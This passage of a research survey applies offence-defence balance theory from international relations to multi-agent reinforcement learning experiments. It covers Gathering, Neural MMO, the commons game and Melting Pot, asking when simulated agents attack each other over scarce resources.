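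He also doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every deal. Leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of moving first, but even they didn't reason that one side would always want to attack, and they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He argues that a first-strike advantage more plausibly leaves fewer acceptable deals, so that bluffing or an issue that is hard to divide is more likely to end in war. Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantages as one kind of commitment problem, in which large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

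In Fearon's analysis, "offensive advantage" can also mean that the attacker suffers smaller losses from fighting than the defender. Fewer deals are then acceptable to both sides, but some always remain. Or it can mean that offence makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, in which case states that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

### The measurement dispute

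In a later paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), Fearon defines the balance as the difference between what a state expects from attacking and what it expects from being attacked. He complains that many writers confuse this with the attacker's chance of winning, which also depends on who is stronger. He gives the example of Germany's early mastery of tank warfare. If the Germans would have done just as well when attacked, tanks gave Germany more power without much changing the offence-defence balance.

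Even with the definition settled, he sees three obstacles to measuring the balance from weapons and doctrines:

- Several technologies change at once. In the nineteenth century armies became far more mobile, but breech-loading rifles also gave them more firepower, and nobody knows how to add the two up.
- An innovation can affect states differently. If a weapon kills more civilians, it may favour offence for an autocracy that wants to fight on foreign soil, and defence for a democracy whose citizens fight harder when attacked.
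- Most weapons serve both purposes, depending on how armies use them.

Fearon concludes that measuring the overall balance this way is virtually impossible, and cites Jack Levy's 1984 review of the field as reaching the same conclusion. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), Stephen Biddle applies the balance to military operations, where the best defenders often give ground and counterattack with reserves. On that view, an inventory of weapons is a poor guide to how hard an attack will be.

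Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann reply that analysts can measure the balance without sorting weapons into offensive and defensive ones. They can take two particular states, assume that both use their forces as well as possible, and estimate how large a force the attacker would need to succeed. Military planners already make estimates of this kind. Fearon finds this reply persuasive within its limits. Each estimate applies only to one pair of states, so it can't explain why a whole century was peaceful or violent.

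Fearon's own solution is to infer the balance from how wars were fought. Long wars of attrition suggest that defence had the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles suggest that offence did. By this measure, defence was stronger in Europe from 1648 to 1789 than from 1815 to 1914. The theory therefore predicts more war in the later period, but wars were more common and, on average, bloodier in the earlier one. He suggests that rulers in the age of mass armies were more cautious because losing a war could bring down their regime. The theory fits two other facts better. The major powers have avoided war with each other since nuclear weapons appeared, and states that share a border fight each other far more often than other states do.

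As Fearon admits, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because decisive wars also occur when outcomes are more variable, whichever side attacks. Van Evera accepts the logic of the caution argument but finds very few leaders in history who treated strong offence as a reason to be careful. His own evidence has a different weakness, because he counts alliances and the behaviour of neutral states as part of the balance. Fearon objects that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to prevent it.

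Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the role of technology more directly by examining railways, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology occasionally favours offence or defence, but that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. This contradicts Van Evera's finding about perceptions, although Van Evera's balance includes much more than technology.

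The same dispute has arisen over cyberspace. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean the likelihood of attack, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable, and asks instead whether a given change favours offence or defence. He reviews nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, and finds that AI strengthens some, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged.

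Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment by both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. In a toy example, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has found. If each finds 10%, the attacker has about 9 usable flaws. At 50% it has 25, and at 90% it is back to 9. An experiment that tests only one level of investment could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

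### Agents that can choose peace

Testing the theory requires agents that can each attack or refrain, which many cyber-defence studies lack. For example, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) trained one learner to break into a simulated server and another to protect it. The attacker could scan the server's ports, try to exploit them, change its address or cancel an attempt. It earned 100 for a successful break-in and lost 80 for hitting a trap. The defender could limit traffic, set traps, close ports or wait. The defender did better than the attacker, and traps and a good view of the traffic did much to prevent break-ins.

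These results are about how well attacks succeed, which is one part of the balance, but they can't show when an agent chooses to attack. The attacker has no peaceful way to earn anything, and the defender has no way to attack, so fear can't lead either of them to strike first. The rewards are also designed to be zero-sum, so the agents can't both prefer peace to fighting. *T* + *S* and 2*R* are both zero, which rules out the condition 2*R* > *T* + *S* in Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma.

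In Bressler and colleagues' mathematical model, two identical states each decide how much to arm and whether to attack. The states calculate their choices rather than learn them. In peace, each keeps its resources, minus its spending on arms, and gets half the value of the issues in dispute. War eliminates the loser, and the winner takes everything but pays the costs of the war. A single parameter sets how likely the attacker is to win for given levels of arms.

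Some invented numbers show how the motives change as that parameter rises. Suppose each state has resources of 1 per period and spends a fixed 0.2 on arms. The disputed issues are worth 0.4, the loser's territory is worth 0.5 to the winner, war costs the winner 0.3 per period, and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. Attacking a peaceful rival then pays if the attacker's chance of winning is above

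(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2) / (0.4 − 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.5) ≈ 63%.

Fear becomes a reason to attack at a lower attacker win rate. If both states attack at once, each wins half the time, so a state that expects an attack does better to attack too once attackers beat defenders more than 50% of the time.

- Below 50%, neither greed nor fear gives a reason to attack.
- Between 50% and 63%, only fear does, and the game is a Stag Hunt.
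- Above 63%, both do, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

An experimenter looking for preemption should therefore aim for the middle range instead of making attacks as effective as possible.

In the full model, states choose their own arms levels. Peace eventually gives way to war as offence improves, which Jervis would expect, but the states' welfare is U-shaped. It is highest when defence is very strong, because keeping the peace then takes few weapons. It is lowest in between, where states have to arm heavily to deter attack and any war is long. It rises again when offence is very strong, because war is likely but short, and being the attacker matters more than having extra weapons. More attacks need not mean more total harm, so a simulation should record both the number of attacks and the harm. Bressler and colleagues warn against reading this as a case for offensive weapons, since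 leaders have often expected quick wars and got years of attrition.

### Settings for a simulated world

A simulation removes most of the obstacles to measurement. The experimenter can change one weapon at a time, make all the agents identical, and replay the same fight a thousand times with A starting it and a thousand times with B starting it. The difference in A's average reward is the first-strike advantage. The experimenter still faces one of Fearon's questions, whether to judge a technology by how agents actually use it or by its best possible use. A learner that hasn't discovered how to take cover will make offence look stronger than it is, so the experimenter needs to repeat the replays as training goes on.

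Each change should apply to every agent. Giving all agents a longer-range beam may change the offence-defence balance, but giving one only to A changes the balance of power. For changes that apply to every agent, the theory implies the following effects.

| What increases | What it does | Predicted first strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attacking | Lowers *T* and *P* | Fewer |
| Duration of harm | Raises *T*, lowers *S* | More |
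| Chance that a first strike disarms | Raises *T*, lowers *S* | More |
| Strength of defended ground | Lowers *T*, raises *S* | Fewer |
| Visibility of intentions | Brings *p* closer to the truth | Fewer between peaceful agents |
| Visibility of weapons | Shows who is stronger, and sometimes who is peaceful | Either direction |

The size of the effect depends partly on whether an attack also lowers the victim's payoff. In the Stag Hunt with *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *S* = 0 and *P* = 1, subtracting 0.5 from the attacker's payoff for each attack raises the strike threshold from 50% to 75%. If the victim loses 0.5 as well, the threshold rises only to 60%, because being caught off guard is now worse.

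How long a strike disables its victim matters most when the harm is permanent. Agents hit by a tagging beam eventually return and can retaliate, so the threat of punishment might keep the peace. If removal is permanent, they are in the position of Fearon's gunslingers, each of whom would most prefer to kill the other without risking retaliation. A strike that disarms its victim also prevents return fire, so total shots could fall even as first strikes rise.

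A strong defensive position protects whoever holds it. Jervis pointed out that an attacker who can quickly build defences may keep what he has just taken. If nobody holds the good positions at the start, making them stronger could start a race to seize them.

The theory's clearest prediction about visibility is that weapons useful only for defence should reassure everyone who sees them. Visible offensive weapons can have the opposite effect. In Abbink, Dong and Huang's rocket game, for instance, far fewer pairs fought when the players couldn't see each other's stocks.

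Most of these settings change greed and fear in the same direction, so even a correctly predicted change in attacks wouldn't show which motive caused it. Changing fear alone requires a setting that lowers *S* and leaves the other three payoffs unchanged. One way is to let each agent store food and, if an agent is hit before it has fired, destroy its store without giving any of it to the attacker.

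## When do reinforcement learners attack over scarce resources?

Reinforcement learners have attacked each other over food in several simulated worlds. The original example is Gathering, in which Leibo and colleagues put two agents in a small grid world with a patch of apples. Picking an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. At each step an agent can move in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag an agent and remove it from the game for a set time. Tagging brings the shooter no reward and the victim no penalty, so it affects their rewards only by keeping the victim from collecting apples.

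The agents were deep Q-networks, the value-estimating learners described earlier. Each could see 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and training lasted 40 million steps. Both agents first acted entirely at random, so about one action in eight was a shot. By the end of training, they still acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value.

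Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to regrow and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often an agent fired, the rate almost always rose. When apples were very plentiful, even agents that gave great weight to future rewards didn't learn to attack, because a single agent couldn't pick the apples as fast as they grew.

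### Removal time is offensive strength

The agents fought more when tagged agents were removed for longer. A longer removal gives the agent that fired more time alone with the apples, so each successful attack is more effective. In the language of war studies, this shifts the balance towards offence. The paper calls the removal time "conflict-cost", but the tagged agent is the one that loses the time, so the result doesn't contradict Jervis's argument that cooperation is more likely when conflict is costly.

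A hypothetical example shows how removal time and scarcity interact. Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.4 apples per step and needs 10 steps to hit its rival twice, during which it picks nothing. The rival doesn't shoot back.

| Apples the patch yields per step | Each agent's share in peace | Apples the attacker gives up to attack | Extra apples per step while the rival is away | Removal time needed for attack to pay |
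|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | More than 10 steps |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | More than 30 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | Never pays |

The last row matches the very plentiful fields in the experiment. Attacking a peaceful rival gains nothing there, however long the rival stays away, but an agent that is tagged and away for 25 steps still misses 10 apples. Agents therefore have no reason to attack out of greed but probably still have a reason to attack out of fear, which is roughly the structure of a Stag Hunt.

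The learners stayed peaceful in such fields, even though their rivals fired at random at first. This is weak evidence that greed, more than fear, started the fighting elsewhere. It is weak because random shots rarely land twice, and a learner whose rival seldom attacks has little reason to strike first even in a Stag Hunt.

Lengthening the removal time can't separate the two motives either, since it raises *T* and lowers *S*. It may also raise *P*, because if two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, they spend less of the episode aiming and more of it eating. Greed and fear therefore both grow, and either one would lead to more shooting.

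### How the payoffs were estimated

To find out which motives Gathering supplies, Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs from agents they had already trained:

1. They trained agents under many combinations of regrowth time and removal time.
2. They took agents from fields with plentiful apples and short removal as cooperators, and agents from fields with scarce apples and long removal as defectors.
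3. For each combination they wanted to analyse, they drew a cooperator and a defector for each of the two players and had them play an episode.
4. They entered the rewards in a two-by-two table as *R*, *T*, *S* and *P*.
5. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, and then calculated greed and fear.

Some combinations weren't social dilemmas. Most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas, so these results cannot show that any attack was preemptive. The paper's payoff estimates show that competition for apples and avoiding removal were both motives for tagging, although the paper comes close to ruling out fear by describing the competition as the only possible motive.

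Another problem with the estimate of fear is that the cooperators learned in fields where being tagged did them little harm, but were then tested in fields where it did them a lot. They had little reason to practise dodging while they learned. Their low scores against defectors, which set *S*, may partly reflect this inexperience, in which case a peaceful agent that was good at evasion would have had less to fear. In the paper's other tests, agents with larger stores of past experience found it easier to avoid tags, which is consistent with this explanation.

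Even a correct estimate of *P* − *S* would measure only the reason to be willing to fight, not the reason to strike *first*. According to Leibo and colleagues, *P* is higher than *S* because two aggressive agents usually alternate in tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires gets none. But an agent that only shot back would get its turns too, so fear is a reason to open fire in Gathering only if the first shot brings an advantage of its own.

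The value of *P* also depends on small details of the rules. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, a 2021 paper on computing strategies for games, used a later game also called Gathering, in which apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. The original version of that game let two agents tag each other in the same step. Learners ended up repeatedly locking each other out, and neither got any food. The researchers treated this as an error and removed simultaneous tags. This made it matter more who fires first, so the change may have strengthened the motive for preemption.

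*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine games for studying social dilemmas, estimates payoffs without moving agents between environments. The researchers train cooperators and defectors in the same game, giving cooperators a shared reward and letting each defector keep its own. They then mix the two kinds in different proportions over 30 episodes and plot how much reward an agent gets by cooperating or defecting, given how many of the others cooperate. Fear means that defecting yields more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it yields more when many do.

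By this measure, six of the nine games show fear and three mainly show greed. But fear here need not involve any threat of attack. In Harvest: Open, apples stop growing back once an agent picks the last one in a patch. A single agent that strips the patches greatly harms the others, which gives them reason to grab what they can. The payoffs have the form that theorists of preemption describe, with eating too fast in place of an attack.

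Leibo and colleagues' second game, Wolfpack, is another reason not to infer aggression from payoffs alone. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone. Agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was higher or the distance was larger. Some of the estimated payoffs matched those of Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the wolves cannot attack each other.

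The two games also differ in which behavior is harder to learn. A wolf has to coordinate with its partner to cooperate, whereas an agent in Gathering can cooperate by picking apples and ignoring its rival. Attacking is harder in Gathering because the agent has to learn to aim at a moving target. The agents learned to do this even though they got no direct reward for attacking.

### Did scarcity cause attacks in other worlds?

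Later studies often found learners attacking each other near food, but few varied the amount of food while keeping everything else the same.

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a platform for simulating up to a million agents at once. In its gathering task, agents can eat food or kill others to have the food to themselves. After training, they rush to the food first, then try to kill each other when they come close. This looks like Gathering on a much larger scale. The behaviour would also fit preemption, because a neighbour close enough to take your food is close enough to kill you. The paper is a short demonstration of the software, and it doesn't compare different amounts of food or test agents that can't shoot back.

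The result doesn't seem to depend on deep Q-networks. *SEA* (2023) proposes a method in which agents share information about their surroundings during training, and compares it with independent learners on a MAgent task with hundreds of agents and thousands of pieces of food. The independent learners included A2C, which uses value estimates to help adjust a policy directly, instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. A2C agents in the middle of the map killed each other over the food, so they gathered it inefficiently. Some independent learners became passive instead and stopped competing for food.

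The Survivor task in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) is the closest thing to a test of scarcity on this scale. With 225 agents, they gathered food and left each other alone, but with 630, those near the food rushed in to eat while those further away began to kill. More agents for the same food means less for each, so the result appears to support the scarcity explanation.

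The rewards make this result hard to interpret, though. Agents received 5 for eating, -1 for dying, -0.1 for attacking alone and 1 for attacking in a group. The killers attacked in groups and couldn't see any food, so a group attack was the best reward available to them, whether or not it freed any food. Crowding mattered, since the same bonus hadn't produced killing among 225 agents, but it may have worked by leaving more agents out of sight of food and putting more potential partners within reach.

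Another MAgent task, jungle, has a stronger form of the same problem. *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as giving agents a reward for eating and a higher one for attacking. Aggression in such a task shows that learners do what earns the most, but not whether they discover attack as a way to deal with scarcity, which is what made Gathering interesting.

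### When the first to strike wins

Neural MMO, a simulated world modelled on online role-playing games, comes closer to the conditions for preemption. In the version described in *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), agents earn a reward of 1 for every time step they stay alive and nothing for killing. They start with 32 units each of food and water and use up one of each per step. A forest tile gives 5 food and then takes time to regrow.

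Agents have 10 health points and three ways to attack. A melee attack does 10 points of damage to an adjacent agent, a ranged attack does 2 points at up to two tiles, and a mage attack does 1 point at up to three tiles and freezes the target for two steps. Each point of damage also transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A melee hit can therefore yield as much food as two forest tiles, plus water, which gives agents a strong motive for predatory attacks.

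Agents have an equally strong motive to strike first. A melee hit kills a healthy agent, so the victim can't hit back. Suarez and colleagues deliberately made melee too powerful to test whether agents would respond, and they note that "the first to strike wins". According to the theory of first-strike advantage, two agents that meet under these rules are in a very dangerous position.

Early in training, the agents learned to keep away from each other. Within a few minutes, their value estimates fell when another agent was nearby. Later they used melee attacks effectively, moving in and out at the edge of their attack range and engaging when they had a chance. Larger populations also spread out over more of the map. The theory's two-by-two games don't include moving away, because players can only attack or hold back. An agent that can leave may avoid the dilemma, at least while there is food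 elsewhere.

Neural MMO can't show how often agents choose to attack, for two reasons. Agents can choose among three attack styles but have no option not to attack, so they avoid fighting mainly by staying out of range. In the main experiments, the software also automatically targeted the agent with the lowest health. Suarez and colleagues trained populations of 16 to 128 agents and reported map coverage and tournament performance for each size, but not how often the agents attacked. Crowding made agents disperse, but its effect on violence remains unknown.

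Later versions kept the mix of motives. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) describes a choice between foraging passively, which is safer, and attacking neighbours to take their resources and reduce competition. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) lets experimenters set the accuracy, damage and reach of each attack style. To test the offence-defence balance, an experimenter could use those settings to vary offensive strength while keeping the food supply fixed.

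### Gathering with newer methods

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) rebuilds Gathering for ten agents, with about 120 places where apples grow. Apples return after 25 steps, and two hits remove an agent for 25 steps. A language model writes a program that controls all ten agents, gets the results, and revises the program three times, so the agents don't learn by trial and error. Gallego used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the programs.

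When the model received only the average reward, it wrote programs that divided the map into strips but also contained elaborate combat routines. In one example, an agent fires whenever it can remove a wounded rival, chases wounded rivals up to eight squares away, fires at any rival within two squares, and flees when one more hit would remove it. When the model also received scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, it wrote a program that gave each agent the apples it could reach soonest, and no agent fired.

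This setup is a poor test of whether scarcity leads to attack, because all ten agents run the same program and the model's goal is to raise their average reward. Taking apples from another copy doesn't raise the average, and time spent aiming lowers it. Neither greed nor fear gives the model a reason to write combat code. The routines more likely reflect the model's existing associations with games about rivals and beams. The fighting probably didn't reduce the harvest much. With Gemini, the ten agents together collected 4.58 apples per step with reward-only feedback and 4.59 with the extra scores, out of the roughly 4.8 the patch could supply.

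Current benchmarks mostly no longer count attacks. SocialJax omits Gathering. It includes three versions of the commons game that Perolat and colleagues studied, but scores them by how many apples remain. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent language models in variants of these games with hidden rules, and reported overharvesting and free-riding.

One of their results does resemble fear. In a team made up entirely of copies of Claude Opus 5.5, agents left some apples to regrow and kept the orchard alive much longer than other teams did. In a mixed team, the Claude agent saw the others strip the trees and stopped holding back, writing in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." It took apples before the others could, but didn't directly harm anyone. Scarcity can thus set off a race for food even where nobody attacks, and researchers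 can't distinguish such a race from a fight if their benchmark measures only the remaining food.

### Predation without a reward

Unlike the studies above, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents no reward to pursue. Its simulated worlds hold more than 60,000 agents at a time, each with its own small neural network. An agent needs water, energy and a material called biomass to live. Once it has collected enough, it can produce a child, whose network is a copy of its own with small random changes. Agents don't learn during their lives, but a behaviour spreads if the agents that show it leave more offspring.

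An attack kills every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker, and the victims' resources drop to the ground, where the attacker can eat them. Total biomass never changes, so whatever one agent holds is unavailable to the rest. Predation evolved under these conditions, and it became more precise when agents could see. In the largest worlds, attacks made up about 1.5% of sighted agents' actions and killed 0.73 agents each on average, compared with 6.5% and 0.24 for agents without vision. The difference was less clear in small worlds, and some high kill rates among blind agents came from agents crowding into one spot.

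Bejjani and colleagues also weakened the attack, which at full strength does 10 points of damage, the most health an agent can have. When they halved the damage, agents attacked much less often, each attack killed fewer victims, and populations grew. Halving it again made little further difference. The drop in attacks is what the offence-defence balance predicts, and the experiment changed the strength of attack directly, whereas removal time in Gathering is a proxy for it. The researchers varied the supply of resources only in worlds where agents couldn't attack, so the simulation doesn't show whether hungrier populations are more violent.

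These attacks can't be retaliation, a motive that Gathering leaves open, because no victim survives a full-strength attack and the agents have no memory of past events. They could still be preemptive in effect, since a lineage that kills any neighbour within reach will lose fewer members to neighbours that do the same. But the victim's biomass is reason enough to kill, even if the victim could never have attacked. If the victim's resources vanished, the attacker would gain no food from killing but would still be in danger from its neighbours, although killing would also still remove a competitor.

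## What do agents learn when attacking can secure a territory?

In Gathering, apples grow back on a fixed schedule, so an agent that removes its rival gains only the apples it can pick until the rival returns. Attacking may be worth more when future food depends on how much the agents leave uneaten, as in the commons game where Perolat and colleagues trained twelve independent learners. An agent that keeps others out of an orchard can let the apples multiply, because nobody else will take them.

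Each apple gives a reward of 1. The chance that an apple regrows depends on how many apples are within two squares of the spot. It is 10% per step with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If agents pick an area bare, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. One hit from an agent's beam removes a rival for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward.

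A learner that had a small map to itself came close to the best possible harvest without exhausting the apples. With twelve learners, an individual's reward says little about how the group is doing, so the researchers defined four measures for the whole group:

- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the group collects per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and 1/12 if one of the twelve collects everything.
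- **Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents collect apples. Picking at a steady rate all episode gives about 500, while stripping the map in the first 400 steps gives about 200.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, which is 12 if nobody gets hit.

Peace therefore measures the time agents lose to hits, not how often they fire. Agents that stay away from each other's beams get the same score as agents that have no beams.

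### Peace, collapse and conflict

Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and ate the apples they found. They gained nothing from tagging and soon stopped, so peace rose steadily while apples stayed plentiful.

The agents then learned to harvest too efficiently. They headed straight for the densest areas and left the apples no time to recover. At the worst point, they emptied the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

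From about episode 1,500, harvests recovered and fighting began. Agents first learned to tag when apples were very scarce, and with further training they also tagged when apples were increasingly abundant. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. Tagged agents can't eat while they are removed, which reduces the pressure on the apples. If every agent is tagged ten times in an episode, only nine of the twelve are harvesting at any one time.

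Perolat and colleagues also trained agents that had no beam and so could not fight. These agents harvested considerably less sustainably and often ran out of apples before the episode ended. The absence of fighting is therefore a poor measure of how well such a group is doing. But the fighting helped only by keeping some agents away from the food, and a smaller group or a limit on picking might have done the same without attacks.

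The agents had given up tagging long before it surged, so they had little to fear from one another when the surge began. They could, however, gain the few remaining apples, so the first attacks in the surge were probably made for gain rather than out of fear.

The later spread of attacks to times of abundance is harder to explain. As in Gathering, when apples are plentiful, an agent gains less by removing a rival but loses more by being removed. By then the other agents were also shooting, so fear could have contributed. But attacks in good times also protect the stock for later, and a network that has learned to fire when apples are scarce may also fire in similar situations. The disarming test described earlier could show whether fear played a part.

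Agents can be territorial even without scarcity. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, aggression and territorial behaviour were more common in the version with abundant food than in the others. Those agents did not learn their behaviour by trial and error in that world, so the result is a poor guide to what reinforcement learners would do.

Perolat and colleagues then estimated the payoffs of tagging by mixing policies that tag with policies that don't, in different proportions, and comparing the rewards. Late in training, a tagger did better than a non-tagger whatever the others did, so greed and fear were both reasons to tag. The only equilibrium was for everyone to tag, but the group as a whole collected the most when seven agents didn't tag and the rest did.

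### Walls and ownership

In the run described earlier with only one armed agent, that agent kept a healthy stock of apples in its territory, while the others exhausted most of the rest of the map. Economists would expect this, because an owner who can keep everyone else out gets the full benefit of leaving apples to regrow. On open ground, neighbours can take the apples an agent leaves.

To see what happens when everyone is armed, the researchers compared four maps:

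| Map | What happened to the most successful early learner |
|---|---|
| Four walled regions, one entrance each | Got far ahead, but the others eventually caught up |
| The same, but apples in one region grow faster | Got far ahead and stayed there |
| Two extra entrances to each region | No lasting advantage |
| No interior walls | No lasting advantage |

A territory with a single entrance is easy to guard because every intruder has to pass through the defender's beam. The first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the harvest. When that agent also held the richest region, the others never matched its harvest. Rewards were more equal on maps that were harder to defend.

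Agents could race to seize strong defensive positions that nobody holds yet. The inequality fits that idea, although the agents here raced over hundreds of episodes to learn how to hold a region. Perolat and colleagues compared equality across the maps, not the number of attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether walls reduce fighting.

Melting Pot, a set of games for testing how agents behave with strangers, provides further evidence that ownership encourages restraint. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained groups of agents with the learning algorithms A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which agents kept their own rewards, and a version in which the group shared them. Two of the games are variants of the commons game, one on an open field and one with apples in rooms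 that a single agent can defend. The table gives the average reward per agent.

| Agents | Open field | Defensible rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 16.1 | 50.6 |
| OPRE, selfish | 16.2 | 52.9 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 16.3 | 99.4 |
| A3C, shared reward | 51.2 | 16.8 |
| OPRE, shared reward | 64.0 | 27.6 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 65.7 | 26.1 |
| Acting at random | 30.0 | 0.3 |

On the open field, the selfish agents did worse than agents acting at random because they destroyed the orchards. In the rooms, they did two to four times as well as agents that shared rewards. A selfish agent that controls an entrance has a reason to look after the apples behind it. Agents that share rewards have less reason to keep each other out, and can also have trouble learning because each agent's reward depends on what all the others do.

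### A peaceful group meets an aggressor

Melting Pot also includes games about territory. In Territory: Rooms, nine agents each start in a room whose walls are the resource. An agent claims a piece of wall by touching it or hitting it with a short claiming beam. After 100 steps, its owner starts receiving a reward from that piece about once every 100 steps. Agents also have a weapon. One hit removes a rival for the rest of the episode and makes all its claims available again, while two hits permanently destroy a piece of wall.

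These rules give a large first-strike advantage, because a victim can never retaliate. They also give agents a reason to attack for gain. But the starting rooms suggest an obvious way to divide the map, and an invader has to destroy valuable walls to get in and leave its own room undefended. Leibo and colleagues point out that this can start a chain of invasions, since an empty room is tempting to the next neighbour.

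The researchers also tested how a trained group copes with unfamiliar agents. After training, they froze the agents' policies and replaced some members of the group with aggressive agents it had never encountered. In one test, eight members of the trained group faced one aggressor, and in the other, one member faced eight. The figures are again average rewards for the agents being tested.

| Agents | With their own group | Eight with one aggressor | One with eight aggressors |
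|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| OPRE, selfish | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
| A3C, shared reward | 199.4 | 160.4 | 12.9 |
| OPRE, shared reward | 112.2 | 70.6 | 15.3 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 233.3 | 161.5 | 4.3 |

A single aggressor reduced average rewards by 20% to 37%, except among selfish V-MPO agents. That loss equals the entire income of about one and a half to three of the eight residents. The selfish V-MPO agents did better with the aggressor than with their own group, perhaps because they were already fighting each other. This is a guess, since the scores don't include the number of attacks.

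A lone agent among eight aggressors did very badly, but an agent trained in that test earned 273.4, more than any group earned in peace. The aggressors fought among themselves, and a careful agent could wait for a battle to end and claim the losers' land. The agents that did badly had the same weapon and opportunities, so they failed for lack of practice.

A peaceful group can become vulnerable because a learner keeps a skill only if its experience continues to reward it. Early in training, when agents still fire at random or fight over land, knowing how to shoot back or escape is useful. Once everyone respects the borders, good and bad defenders earn the same reward, so training can erase the skill while improving something else. The loss doesn't affect the agents' rewards until a stranger attacks, and agents with frozen policies can't relearn the skill. Leibo and colleagues expected a group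 that had forgotten self-defence to do much worse than one that divided the land just as fairly but could still defend itself. They didn't train two such groups to compare.

The commons game with defensible rooms comes closest to that comparison. Selfish V-MPO agents, which could guard a room, still earned 81.2 when four of them joined twelve strangers that were quick to shoot, which was 18% less than they earned with their own group. For V-MPO agents that shared rewards, earnings fell 82%, from 26.1 to 4.7. These agents were already worse at this game, so poor defence may not be the only reason for the drop.

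A newcomer can lower a group's rewards without being violent. In Territory: Open, a version without rooms, one test introduces a stranger that claims as much land as it can but seldom shoots. The selfish A3C group's average reward fell from 77.3 to 53.1. According to the designers, the right response is often to shoot the stranger early so that the rest can divide the land fairly. Since the stranger is unlikely to attack, shooting it would be a preventive strike at most, and the aim would be to protect land rather than lives.

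### Does aggression persist with new partners?

The aggressive agents in Territory: Rooms got no reward for shooting. They earned the normal reward for territory but trained alongside other agents that got a bonus for attacking. They became aggressive during this training and remained so when the researchers placed them with agents they had not trained with.

In terms of the strike threshold, the bonus raised *p*, the probability that a neighbour would attack, but did not change the rules of the game for the aggressors. An experimenter looking for preemption would make this kind of change. But neighbours that fight each other also leave land empty, so violent neighbours made invasion more profitable as well as peace more dangerous. Leibo and colleagues also set out to produce particular behaviours and rejected agents that didn't show them. Their experiment therefore shows that this kind of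 training can produce aggression, but not how often it does.

The aggression persisted partly because the test froze the agents' policies, so they couldn't unlearn it. Their networks still had a memory of recent events, so an aggressor could in principle behave differently once its new neighbours turned out to be peaceful. A stronger test would let the aggressors keep learning among peaceful agents and measure how quickly the attacks faded.

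*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) changed the rules so that removing an agent takes two hits, which gives the victim a chance to flee or fire back. Claimed walls also start giving reward after 25 steps instead of 100. The new version adds a neighbour that never claims land, moves or shoots, so any other agent can remove it. In the version with rooms, an agent that takes this neighbour's land may end up with more than it can defend, which could tempt other neighbours and start a cascade of conflict. In the reverse test, a single trained agent meets eight of these inert neighbours and can earn the most by taking a very large share of the map.

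An experimenter could use inert neighbours to look for attacks that can't be self-defence, much like the test of disarming a rival. This would require counting shots, because the standard Melting Pot score includes only the reward of the agents under test. Even then, those agents might shoot out of habit, because they trained with armed neighbours.

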